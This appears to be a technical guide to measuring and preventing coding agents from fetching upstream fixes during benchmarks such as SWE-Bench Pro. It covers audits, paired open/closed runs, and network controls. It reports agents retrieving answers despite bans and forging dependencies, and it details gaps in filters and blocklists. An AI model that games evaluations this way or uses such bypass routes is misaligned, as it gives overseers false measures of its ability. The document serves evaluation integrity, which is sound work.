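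Matching addresses to the task produces fewer false alarms. For tablelib, the list would include the GitHub repository, the issue number, pull request 412, the hash of the fixing commit, the package's name on PyPI and every release from 2.3.1 onwards. A check for the pull request number alone would miss a downloaded release, a mirror or the current `reader.py`. The identifiers also differ between benchmarks. *Ouroboros* reports that task IDs in SWE-Bench Pro contain the fixing commit, so an agent that sees the ID has a direct pointer to the answer. In SWE-bench, Django's task IDs contain pull request numbers, while its commit messages cite tickets from a separate bug tracker. Kim and colleagues therefore advise checking dates first. A commit that predates the base commit is legitimate history, even if its number or subject seems to match closely.

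A language model can read the whole trajectory and judge cases that pattern matching cannot settle. Jain gave the auditor the problem and the trajectory but not whether the run passed. This is sensible, because knowing that a run succeeded could make an innocent search look suspicious. Kim and colleagues give their judge the reward and both the submitted and reference patches, and warn it not to infer hacking from a high reward. This lets the judge compare the patches, but also gives it more opportunity to reason backwards from the result.

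The best evidence on such auditors' errors comes from Ludwig and colleagues, who used a panel of three models and took the majority verdict. Two of the authors labelled 400 runs by one agent, dividing the tasks between them. They agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. The average conceals large differences between conditions:

- With an open network and the default prompt, agreement was 95% on attempts and 93% on successes. Most successes in this condition were fetches.
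- With the network closed, agreement on successes fell to 70%. The panel found successes in 18 of 100 runs where the humans saw none, and missed 12 that the humans found.
- With an open network and a prompt that banned outside solutions, the humans found successes in 33 of 100 runs and the panel in only 10.

In the full results for this agent, memory accounts for nearly all the successes the panel recorded in the two conditions with poor agreement. Judges apparently recognise a download well but struggle to tell remembered code from original work, which is another reason to keep memory out of the label. The sample favoured tasks with mixed results, so its rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. The panel was the same three models whose runs the study evaluated. A second human label for each run would have shown how often people disagree.

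A close match to the reference patch doesn't prove that the agent fetched the fix, although it can be detected without the trajectory. The agent may have fixed a small bug on its own or remembered the fix. The issue text may also give the solution away. Dan and colleagues found task descriptions that went through the reference patch file by file, so an agent that followed them would produce a close match. Sometimes the matching code already exists elsewhere in the repository, and the agent only had to adapt it.

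A close match between the agent's code and the reference patch is a good reason to read the trajectory, but it should not decide the label. In the Django run, the agent's code matches the reference patch, which puts an existing loop under one new condition. The agent might have arrived at that condition by itself, because it had legitimately read an older commit about the same feature before the fetch. It also kept the old wording of a comment that the reference patch rewrites, and someone comparing the texts could take that as a sign of independent work. The request for pull request 14122 and the response to it are much better evidence of whether the agent took the answer.

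## Measuring how often agents fetch the fix and how much it raises scores

A benchmark team can measure upstream lookup in two ways. In an audit, a person or a model reads the trajectories and labels those in which the agent obtained the fix. In a paired run, the same system attempts the same tasks with and without outside access. The open-closed gap is the score with access minus the score without it.

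An audit measures how often agents take the answer, including on tasks they would have solved anyway. A paired run measures how much access raises the score, but doesn't identify the runs that used it. Suppose an agent fetches the fix on 50 of 100 tasks like the tablelib one and passes all 50, but could have repaired 45 of those bugs without help. The audit gives a fetch rate of 50%, but the gap between the scores with and without access is 5 points. Judging whether a published score is inflated requires the gap, while a developer who wants to know what the agent will do on an open network needs the audit.

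A gap can also appear when no agent has looked for the fix, because blocking network access may stop an agent from installing a test tool or running a test.

Showing that agents could have reached the answer is weaker evidence than either measurement. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on public benchmarks. They rated retrieval during the run as open in seven and partly open in two. They confirmed no case of it, but for many of the set-ups the records were too incomplete to show whether agents had taken the fix. They also tried 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks. Of these, 35 returned a page linked to the task among the top ten results, but only 7 led directly to the answer.

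### Cursor's study of Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5

Jain's study includes both measurements for the same model. It was published by Cursor, which makes coding tools and sells one of the models tested, Composer 2.5. The audit covered 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, equal to the number of public tasks in the benchmark. The model ran at "max", its highest reasoning-effort setting. Opus found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web in 57% of the runs, and retrieved the fix from the git history in 9%.

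Jain then ran the tasks again in a closed setting that restricted the network and also sealed the git history, so the gaps cover both routes. The study does the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of similar tasks in several programming languages. The table gives a selection of the results:

| System (effort setting) | Benchmark | Open | Closed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
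| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | Multilingual | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | Multilingual | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | Multilingual | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |
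| Opus 4.6 (max) | Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 also lost less than 1 point. Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. The Claude results support this, but the GPT models show no such increase. Their gaps on Multilingual were also generally smaller, at 1.1 to 3.8 points. Higher effort seems to widen the gap. For Opus 4.8, it was 4 to 5 points at the low, medium and high settings and 8 to 9 points at the two highest, perhaps because a longer run gives the model more chances to look something up.

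The gaps are large enough to change a ranking. Jain tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on Multilingual. Closing access moved Cursor's Composer 2.5 from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor published this result even though it was unfavourable to its own model, which is reassuring, but the same article recommends benchmarks built from private code, and Cursor has one.

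Jain gives no error margins, and some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that a single pair of runs on about 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. But all 18 gaps on Multilingual are positive, and if chance alone explained them, some would probably be negative.

If the closed setting broke tasks, that would also make every gap positive. The results for Opus 4.6 are good evidence against this, because its score barely dropped in the same setting. Closing access could still have broken tasks that were already too hard for Opus 4.6. The gaps may also be too small, because the closed setting let agents install from package registries, where later releases could contain the fix.

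### How many of the fetched passes survived

The audit and the paired run together give a rough estimate of how often Opus 4.8 needed the fix that it retrieved. With access open, it solved 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro, and it had retrieved the fix in 63% of those successes:

0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points

Closing access lowered the score by 14.1 points, about a quarter of the 54.9 points from passes with a retrieved fix. Without access to the fix, the model failed about 100 of those 400 tasks and solved the rest again.

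The share was similar among the copied solutions that Dan and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro. Of these 351 passing solutions, 114 (32%) no longer passed once GitHub was blocked. Losing those 114 passes would lower the score on the full 731-task benchmark by 15.6 points if nothing else changed, which is close to the loss for Opus 4.8.

The estimate for Opus 4.8 rests on several assumptions:

- The audited runs are the ones behind the score of 87.1%, or at least resemble them.
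- The auditor's labels are correct.
- Every lost pass was one in which the agent had retrieved the fix. If closing access broke some tasks, or if the model failed some by chance that it had solved honestly before, then fewer than a quarter of the retrieved passes depended on the fix.
- No task went from failing to passing. Any that did would hide some of the losses, and the true share would be higher.

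The one-third estimate from Dan and colleagues doesn't depend on the last assumption because it counts only tasks the model had solved. But it may be slightly too high, since a few of those tasks would probably have failed in a second open run too. In both studies, some of the remaining passes may also have come from memory.

The sealed git history adds another uncertainty to Cursor's figures. Only 9% of runs mined the history, so on the same assumptions, history mining accounts for at most 9 of the 14.1 points and the restricted network accounts for the remaining 5 or more. History mining probably contributed much less than 9 points, because an agent without the history could often have found the same fix online.

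Comparing the pass rates of runs that fetched the fix and runs that didn't is a poor substitute for a paired run, because the agents chose when to look and the two groups may differ in difficulty. In the networked runs audited for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 96% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Since 71% of all these runs fetched the fix, multiplying 0.71 by the 25-point difference gives an estimated gap of about 18 points. The true gap would be larger if agents mostly looked up hard tasks and smaller if they mostly looked up easy ones.

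Agents may fetch fixes often even when network access barely raises their scores. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on the finished V2 tasks, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs (5.0%) contacted code hosts, and 25 (3.9%) downloaded the task's own repository. With the network closed, Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%), so open access could have raised its score by at most 0.6 points, however often it looked things up. When a model can already solve nearly every task, only an audit can detect the lookups.

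### Paired runs on game projects

The tasks in *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) are larger than most bug fixes. In each of the 72 tasks, an agent writes part of the rules of a game made with Godot, an open-source game engine. In 23 of them, the repository tasks, the agent works inside an existing project, and 20 of these tasks come from public projects. Some were made by removing a whole component, which the agent has to rewrite. The original component is still online, just as the upstream fix is for a bug. Correct solutions to the repository tasks average 316 lines, compared with 33 for the reference patches in SWE-bench, so copying one saves an agent much more work.

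Che and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness on the repository tasks, pairing each run that had open network access with a run that did not. They searched the trajectories for web addresses, search queries and shell commands, then read what the agents had retrieved. Four of the five combinations retrieved upstream source code, and the researchers found direct copying in the runs they checked by hand. All four solved more of the repository tasks with the network open.

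The direction of the effect is clear, but 23 tasks are too few to measure its size well. Each task is worth 4.3 points. In the closed runs of all 20 combinations in the main experiment, the number of repository tasks solved ranged from 1 (4.3%) to 10 (43.5%). Three of the models attempted the full benchmark three times, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points over 72 tasks. If the repository tasks vary as much, the standard deviation would be about 7 points on 23 tasks, and about 10 points for the difference between two runs. A gap of one or two tasks for any single combination could easily be chance. If access had no effect, all four scores would still rise about one time in 16, ignoring ties.

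The prompts also differed, since only the closed runs included a note that the agent had no internet access and should work from the local files. This note can keep an agent from wasting time on failed requests, so it may have raised the closed scores and narrowed the gaps. The comparison can't separate the effect of the note from the effect of access.

### Why the rates run from 5% to 57%

Some rates fall outside this range. The lowest comes from *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into tasks for agents. Its builders had declared the network closed, but 19 set-up scripts switched it to public. A later inspection of 5,314 runs found 455 commands directed at upstream projects and 21 confirmed fetches. Thirteen of the runs with a confirmed fetch passed. Even if all 13 depended on the fetch, they would add only about 0.2 points to the overall score.

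| Study | System | Tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | DeepSeek and Qwen models | SWE-bench Verified | Fetched the upstream fix | 71% |
| Jain | Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | Found the fix on the web | 57% |
| Dan and colleagues | Opus 5 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Contacted a code host | 5.0% |
| Rajendhran | 38 combinations of agent and settings | Ten private pull requests | Retrieved the solution and used GitHub's tools or search | 3.5% |
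| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | Claude models | SWE-bench Verified | Fetched the upstream fix | 0.9% |
| *ScienceIDE* | Several agents' runs combined | Scientific software | Confirmed fetch | 0.4% |

The rates don't all measure the same thing. An agent can contact a code host without obtaining the fix, so the 5.0% for Opus 5 would be lower under Jain's definition, and the difference between it and the 57% would be larger.

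How often agents fetch the fix depends largely on the model. On the same benchmark, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it about 80 times as often as the Claude models. Rajendhran's audit, which counted local git history as well as GitHub, found that Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of 30 runs, while all the other models combined did so in 29 of 309. At its "XHigh" setting, Grok 4.5 did so seven times in Cursor's harness and seven times in another, Grok Build. The behavior is clearly not limited to one harness, though there are too few runs to rule out a harness effect. After Rajendhran replaced the affected runs with new ones made without access to the solution, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth.

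But the model can't be the whole explanation, because the table's three rates for Claude models range from 0.9% to 57%. The prompt may explain part of the difference. Jain notes that attempts to retrieve the answer increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In the networked runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the prompt told agents to work offline, but the network settings did not yet enforce this. The Claude models may have followed an instruction that the others ignored. An explicit ban also greatly reduced lookup in the experiments by Ludwig and colleagues.

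The harness determines which tools the agent has. An agent with built-in web search can look up a fix more easily than one that has to write its own web requests, and a longer time limit gives an agent more chances to do so. The tasks also affect how often agents search. Dan and colleagues had rewritten many unclear task descriptions before the final release, and Opus 5 could solve nearly all of the resulting tasks without help, so it had less reason to search. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, by comparison, Opus 4.8 solved only 73.0% of tasks with access closed.

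The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so they cannot show how much each one contributes. A team that wants the rate for its own set-up has to measure it, and measure it again after changing the model or the prompt.

### How to design a paired run

The open and closed runs should differ only in internet access, with the same model version, harness, container image, time limit and prompt. Ideally, the prompt doesn't mention the internet. If the agent in the closed runs needs to be told that it is offline and should work only from local files, a third set of runs can repeat the local-files instruction with the network open. It also helps to do all the runs within the same few weeks, because both the web and hosted models can change.

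To measure only the effect of network access, a team should seal the git history in both settings. To measure both routes, it can seal the history first and then close the network as well, which gives a separate gap for each. Cursor's comparison can't separate the two effects because it closed both routes together.

Equal time limits are fair but may affect the two settings differently. An agent that copies a fix can finish quickly, while one without access has to write its own and may lose time to requests that hang before failing. In the closed V2 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 of 642 tasks, although 65 of the unfinished patches still passed. The report should state how many runs reached the limit in each setting.

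Repeated runs are necessary because the same system solves somewhat different tasks each time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeating an unchanged run altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks on a set of 45 hard ones, and of 6% to 8% on a larger set with one of the DeepSeek models. The changes mostly cancel out in the total score, but not always. In one round on the larger set, two harnesses with that DeepSeek model differed significantly, by 3.4 points, but over both rounds the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

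The analysis should compare the runs task by task. Let *b* be the number of tasks that the system solves only with access open, *c* the number that it solves only with access closed, and *n* the number of tasks. The gap in percentage points is:

gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

If access makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. An exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. When its builders blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, a split too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

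Tasks with the same result in both settings add nothing to the test, so small benchmarks are of little use. At a typical rate of change, about six of 45 tasks will differ, and even if all six favour open access, the result is barely significant. Several repeats on a few hundred tasks are a reasonable minimum for detecting a gap smaller than 5 points.

Before the paired run, the team should check that every task still works with access closed. The reference patch should pass and an empty patch should fail, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 tasks in V2. But that check covers only the grader, which may have network access when the agent does not. In V2, the grader's network was open because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run. An agent working offline might be unable to run those tests. Running the project's existing tests in the agent's own container with the network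 closed would show whether it can.

The agent's tools also need checking. OpenCode, one of the harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, downloads its search program on first use. That download fails offline, so the researchers installed the program beforehand. They also dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose grading needs a public web service.

Auditing the open runs makes the paired run much more informative, particularly if the system has completed two open runs. Suppose the agent obtained the fix on 200 tasks in the first open run. If it solves 190 of these tasks in the second open run and 140 in the closed run, about 50 of the passes depended on access. Using the second open run as the baseline avoids attributing chance failures to the closed network.

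On tasks where the agent did not fetch the fix in the first open run, the second open run and the closed run should score nearly the same. The scores may differ slightly because the agent may fetch some of those fixes in the second open run. If the closed score is much lower, the audit may have missed some fetches, or closing the network may have broken some tasks. Reading the trajectories of tasks the agent solved only with network access should show which happened.

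## Restricting network access during the task

A team can ask an agent not to fetch the fix, or it can block the request. The measures range from a line in the prompt to a container that can contact only the language model. The table shows how well each measure protects the tablelib task when used alone. The model endpoint is the address at which the harness calls the model, and a hosted web search runs on the model provider's servers.

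| Measure | Hosted web search for pull request 412 | Shell request for pull request 412 | Download of release 2.3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to look up the fix | Works | Works | Works |
| No web tools | Fails | Works | Works |
| Commands blocked by keyword | Works | Mostly fails | Works, unless the filter covers package managers |
| Forbidden domains | Works | Fails, except through unlisted mirrors | Works |
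| Proxy to package registries only | Works | Fails | Works, unless the team filters releases |
| Model endpoint only | Works | Fails | Fails |

No network rule for the container stops a hosted search, so a team has to deal with web tools separately, whichever rule it chooses.

### Telling the agent not to look

Telling an agent not to look up fixes doesn't block its network access. The best evidence that the instruction still helps comes from Ludwig and colleagues, who saw a large drop in attempted lookups when they added an explicit ban. They ran the same models with and without the ban, so the wording probably caused the drop.

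Other studies banned lookups in every run, so they show how much fetching remains but not how much the ban prevented. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, a benchmark of feature requests with hidden security risks. The prompt prohibited retrieving the reference implementation, but the agents had network access and the full git history. They retrieved it in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model in up to 40% of its runs. Most of the agents that retrieved it used the git history, so the rate for network fetches alone was lower.

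In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the DeepSeek and Qwen models usually fetched the upstream fix despite a prompt telling them to work offline, while the Claude models almost never did. The researchers discarded the results of those runs and enforced the restriction at the network level instead. An instruction seems to be enough for some models but nearly useless for others, and a team can't tell which kind it has without auditing the runs.

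A ban is also hard to word precisely. Yang and colleagues listed the forbidden sources in their ProgramBench prompt, including code hosts, source archives and package managers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still unsure whether it could download a dependency that happened to be in the same GitHub repository as FFmpeg, the program it had to rebuild. In another task, it read the published documentation of the package it was rebuilding, and four of nine judges called that a violation. A ban for tablelib should therefore describe the forbidden content (later code, tests or discussion of this bug, from any source) and specify separately which downloads are allowed. Otherwise, a cautious agent might not install a test tool it needs.

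Hiding the project's name is not enough either. In *DoGBench* (2026), agents update a project's documentation after a change to its code. An earlier version of the benchmark masked the source's identity, but agents still retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs. Masking would be even harder in a bug-fix task, where the package's name usually appears throughout the code.

Some teams have given agents web access without apparent harm. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, allowed it through tools and the command line. Web access made up less than 1% of tool calls, and a manual check found no agent looking up the pull request. But the result may not hold for models newer than those tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Jain found that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. A team that relies on this result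 should repeat the check with its own model.

### Removing web tools

Many harnesses give the model a search tool and a page-fetching tool as well as a shell. Disabling search and page fetching makes it harder to find pull request 412, but the agent can still use `curl`, `git` or `pip` in the shell.

A container's firewall can block a web tool only if the tool fetches pages from inside the container. With a hosted tool, the harness sends the conversation and a list of allowed tools to the model endpoint. When the model calls the search tool, the provider's servers run the search and add the results to the model's context. The container contacts only the model endpoint, which the firewall has to allow. If the harness runs outside the container, its fetch tool also bypasses the firewall, because it uses the connection of the machine the harness runs on.

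For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues closed the container's network and also disabled the web tools in Claude Code and the hosted search in Codex. The agent may be able to change the harness's settings if they are inside the container, so it is safer to route model calls through an external gateway that removes hosted tools from every request.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* bans web-fetch and equivalent retrieval tools from its evaluations. However, its SWE-bench Verified evaluation uses mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. The ban removes no tools in that setup, and blocking downloads from the shell requires a network rule or a command filter.

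The same policy forbids `git log` and `git show`, which can reveal later commits. If an agent's configuration can't disable these commands, the team searches the finished trajectories and marks a passing run as failed if either appears. The penalty doesn't cover web requests. It is easy to apply but crude. Developers use `git log` to find out why a line of code was written, and in a repository without later commits it can't reveal the fix, so an agent could run it, repair the bug on its own and still be marked as failed.

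The team accepts losing the links and images in the issue, but task builders can avoid most of this loss. They can save the linked images and files in the container beforehand, after checking that none of them shows the fix.

*BeyondSWE* lets its search-augmented agent, SearchSWE, search the web and fetch pages, but uses a blocklist to exclude material from the target repository that would reveal the solution. The agent can still read documentation and related projects, which matters because some of the benchmark's tasks need a migration guide or specialist scientific knowledge. A web tool is easier to filter than a shell because every request goes through one program, but the filter only helps if the shell has no open connection of its own.

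### Blocking commands by keyword

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen team thought it unreasonable to cut off agents' network access completely during reinforcement learning, because agents need it to set up environments, read documentation and install packages. The team instead added a filter that checks the text of each tool call. If a call contains both a repository link, such as a project's GitHub address, and a network keyword, such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, the harness blocks it and tells the agent which action was prohibited.

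Applied to tablelib, the rule gives these results:

| Command | Repository link | Network keyword | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git clone` with tablelib's GitHub address | Yes | `git` | Blocked |
| `curl` with the address of pull request 412 | Yes | `curl` | Blocked |
| `pip download tablelib==2.3.1` | No | None | Runs |
| `git grep` for tablelib's GitHub address in the checkout | Yes | `git` | Blocked, although it uses no network |

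The `pip` command doesn't match the rule because it contains neither a listed keyword nor a repository link. It names a package and a version, and pip gets the registry's address from its settings. The downloaded archive still contains the four lines of the fix. Adding `pip` to the keywords wouldn't help, because the rule also requires a repository link. The filter needs a separate rule for the target package or for package downloads in general.

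Wang and colleagues used a broader command filter when they collected training data. Besides `git clone` and `git remote`, it blocks package retrieval through npm, yarn and `pip download`. This stops the agent from downloading release 2.3.1 with these commands, but it also stops the agent from using them to fetch ordinary dependencies.

Both filters can miss a request that comes from a script or a build tool, as can a search for commands in a trajectory. Whether they also block harmless commands depends on how they match text. A filter that matches "git" even inside longer words would block any command with a GitHub link in it.

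The Qwen team reports that reward hacking was effectively eliminated, based on a manual inspection of trajectories. The team gives no rate of hacking before or after the filter was added, and doesn't say whether the inspectors counted downloading a later release from a registry as a hack. The filter probably did stop the direct GitHub requests it was designed to block. It works best as an addition to a network rule, since its feedback can keep an agent from repeating a request that will never succeed.

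### Forbidding a list of domains

A domain block applies to the connection, so it works however the command is worded. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, uses one when it tests models on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS describes a script that blocks five GitHub addresses when the container starts: the main site, the API, and the servers for raw files, source archives and stored objects.

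The script puts these addresses in the container's hosts file, which programs normally check before querying an outside server for a site's address. A false entry there makes `git`, `curl` and most other programs fail in the same way. The file is quick to set up, but it matches only exact names, so every server needs its own line. The list omits the separate server that delivers diffs, which the agent in the Terraform example used. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to edit the file. CAIS warns that the fixes may not be comprehensive.

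*VulnBump* has a longer blocklist, which covers GitHub and three services that mirror its files (jsDelivr, raw.githack and Sourcegraph). It also sets corresponding rules for Claude Code's fetch tool and leaves GitHub's command-line program out of the environment. Agents can still reach the package registries, as well as changelogs and migration guides hosted outside GitHub.

Even this limited block interfered with ordinary work:

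- Gradle, a build tool for Java, normally downloads its own program files from GitHub, so the builders put copies in the container.
- Agents lost any release notes hosted on GitHub, which are useful when upgrading a package.
- Two repositories fetch files from GitHub during setup. The builders exempted them from the block, so only the fetch tool's rules apply there and the shell can still reach GitHub.

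A blocklist suits VulnBump, where agents need much of the web and the builders know which site to block. It suits a bug-fix task less well because the fix may also be on a registry, in a Linux distribution, on the project's own bug tracker or in a copy of the benchmark, and the builders would have to think of every such place. With a list of permitted sites, they only have to know which sites the task needs.

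### Allowing only package registries

Jain describes a harness at Cursor that takes the second approach. It denies outside connections by default, and a proxy (a program that forwards requests) lets the agent install dependencies from a list of package registries. This blocks GitHub and its mirrors, Django's bug tracker and any web page that reproduces the benchmark. The agent can still install a missing test tool, but it can't read online documentation or install a dependency directly from a code host.

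The agent can also download tablelib 2.3.1, because PyPI is on the list. A proxy that forwards encrypted traffic normally receives the name of the site but not the page or file requested, so it can allow or block PyPI as a whole but can't distinguish release 2.3.0 from 2.3.1. To filter releases, a team needs to replace the registry with a server that omits later ones, such as a local package mirror or a registry snapshot. Jain fairly calls the proxy a best-effort control.

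Blocking GitHub but allowing package registries leaves a gap for SWE-bench, whose 12 projects all publish on PyPI. The gap may matter even more for Go, because the Go module proxy can serve the source of almost any public Go project, including applications not meant to be installed as libraries. SWE-Bench Pro contains several such applications, so allowing the proxy restores much of the access that blocking GitHub removed.

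The team also has to make the proxy unavoidable. Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables, which the agent can read and unset. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, notes that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." The containers it describes run under a network policy that denies direct outside connections and access to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hold credentials. They can reach only a tunnel back to the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication. An agent that unsets the variables there loses access to packages and still can't connect directly to outside hosts.

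*BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks in computational biology, adds a procedure for requesting access. Agents can use the main registries for Python, R, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Ruby without asking, along with Conda, Debian and Ubuntu packages. They must call a tool to request access to any other site, and are instructed to try a package manager first. This broad list does little harm when a task's answer is a research finding. For bug-fix tasks, the request tool may be more useful than the list, because it could let an agent open an image linked in the issue, provided someone checks the page's contents.

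The final runs in *What Does a Harness Buy?* blocked all network access except to the model endpoint and the host machine, which served a package mirror. If such a mirror carries later releases of the target package, the agent can get the fix without using the internet.

### Allowing only the model endpoint

SWE-Bench Pro V2 changes the network rule as a run progresses:

1. **Setup.** The network is open, so the harness can be installed in the task's container.
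2. **Agent's work.** The container can reach one address, the model endpoint. There is no package registry on the list.
3. **Grading.** The network is open again because 32 of the 642 tasks download dependencies while their tests run.

Dan and colleagues reopen the network only after the agent has finished, when they grade the patch in a fresh container. However, the patch's code runs during grading and could in principle make network requests. If the team stored the dependencies of those 32 tasks in advance, they could close the network during grading too. Che and colleagues run the GameLogicBench judge in a separate container with no network.

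Blocking network access during grading without that preparation can make correct repairs fail. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader has an option to block it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) replayed reference patches offline, and the patches for two tasks, from the projects Flipt and Tutanota, failed every time. Each of those runs logged network errors, which may have caused the failures. In V2, where the grader has network access, the reference patch for the Flipt task passes. The Tutanota task is no longer in the benchmark.

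A container can work without a network connection if the harness runs outside it, calls the model from there and sends commands in. *XRepoSkill* (2026), a study of reusable skills for coding agents, starts its SWE-Bench Pro containers without a network, so `git fetch`, `curl` and `pip install` all fail. It notes that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the official images, which keep the Git history and network access. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state the network rule alongside the model and harness.

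Agents that share a machine can copy each other's work even without network access. In the earlier version of *DoGBench*, 6% of runs copied directly from other agents' trajectories because the agents shared a machine. The current version gives each run a fresh container and allows connections only to the model providers.

### What agents lose when the network closes

Missing packages are the most obvious problem, since an agent may spend its time on a failed installation instead of the bug. Some agents in V2 forged a dependency they could not download, but grading in a clean container rejected the result. The builders need to supply everything that the tests and ordinary debugging require before they close the network.

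Restricting network access can also cut the agent off from online documentation, which is easy to overlook. An agent can often read the source code of an installed dependency instead, but that is slower than reading a manual, and the code may contain no explanation of a file format or scientific method. A copy of the manuals as they stood at the base commit would help, and would also keep the agent from relying on descriptions of newer behaviour.

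The instructions should say that there is no network. When Dan and colleagues repaired the tasks for V2, they added a missing fact about the environment, such as the absence of a network or the exact version of a dependency, to five sets of instructions. Without this information, an agent may plan around an installation that can't work. Even an agent that knows there is no network may try to look up the answer. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original code in half of its runs, and every attempt failed. Refusing network requests immediately is better than letting them time out.

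A closed network also makes the task less like a developer's normal work, so Jain limits the strict rules to benchmarks built from the history of public projects. For public bug-fix tasks, allowing only the model endpoint is the best default because it blocks both registries and code hosts, and the builders can make up for most of the losses beforehand. If a task needs a registry, a filtered one is the next best choice.

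### Checking the block from inside the container

A configuration file shows what the team intended to block. To find out what the agent can reach, someone has to try it from the agent's position. For tablelib, the checks would be:

1. **Use the agent's conditions.** Open a shell in the same container image, as the same user and during the agent's phase of the run. A test during setup or grading may meet a different network rule.
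2. **Call the model.** The call should succeed. If it fails, the container may simply have no working connection, and the other failures prove little about the rule.
3. **Try the code host.** Request the page, diff and API record of pull request 412, the current `reader.py` and a source archive, then try `git fetch`. All of these should fail. GitHub uses different servers for some of them, so one refused request is not enough.
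4. **Try the target package.** Run `pip download --no-cache-dir --no-deps tablelib==2.3.1`, which should fail. If the rules allow packages, download a permitted dependency in the same way to make sure that pip itself works. Repeat the test with any other package managers in the container.
5. **Bypass the proxy settings.** Unset the proxy variables and repeat the requests. Then try a direct connection to an outside numeric address, over both versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6). The network should refuse them all.
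6. **Test the web tools.** Put a random phrase on a public page that the team controls and ask the agent to fetch it. If the phrase comes back, a tool is getting out. For a search tool, also look for web search in the list of tools sent to the model, because a new page may not appear in search results yet.
7. **Look at the neighbours.** Try to reach the host machine, other containers, shared folders and the cloud metadata service. List the contents of any package mirror and search it for tablelib 2.3.1 or later.
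8. **Time the failures.** A blocked request should fail within a second or two. If it hangs, change the rule so that it refuses the connection instead of ignoring it.
9. **Repeat after changes.** Run the checks again after an update to the harness, the image or the network rules, and keep the output with the scores. CAIS warns that official images may still lack its fixes, so a team that switches back to them could lose the block without noticing.

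## Pinning dependencies and serving packages from an offline cache

If an agent's container can reach only the language model, the agent can't download packages, so the task's builders have to supply them beforehand. Dependency pinning fixes the version of each package, and an offline package cache stores the files. Pinning alone doesn't stop an agent from downloading tablelib 2.3.1, and a carelessly filled cache may contain that release.

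### What pins and hashes control

A pin names one exact version of a package. In Python, it is a line such as `linesplit==1.4.2` in a requirements file, which pip reads when someone runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`. As pip's *Repeatable Installs* explains, `pip freeze` writes such a file from a working environment and includes packages installed as dependencies of other packages.

A requirements file can also list hashes of the package files' contents, and pip then rejects any download that doesn't match. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a hash on one line normally turns on checking for the whole installation, and pip stops with an error if any dependency lacks a pin or a hash.

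Like a lockfile, the requirements file has no effect on an installation that doesn't use it, such as `pip install tablelib==2.3.1`. Other package managers leave similar gaps:

- `npm ci` installs what *package-lock.json* lists. As npm documents, it fails if that file disagrees with the project's own list of dependencies, and it can't add a single package. The ordinary `npm install` command can.
- Cargo, the package manager for Rust, has a `--locked` option that stops a command if the lockfile is missing or would change. An agent can leave the option out.
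- Go compares downloads with the hashes in a file called *go.sum*. If the project has never used a version before, Go normally looks up its hash in a public database and adds it to the file.

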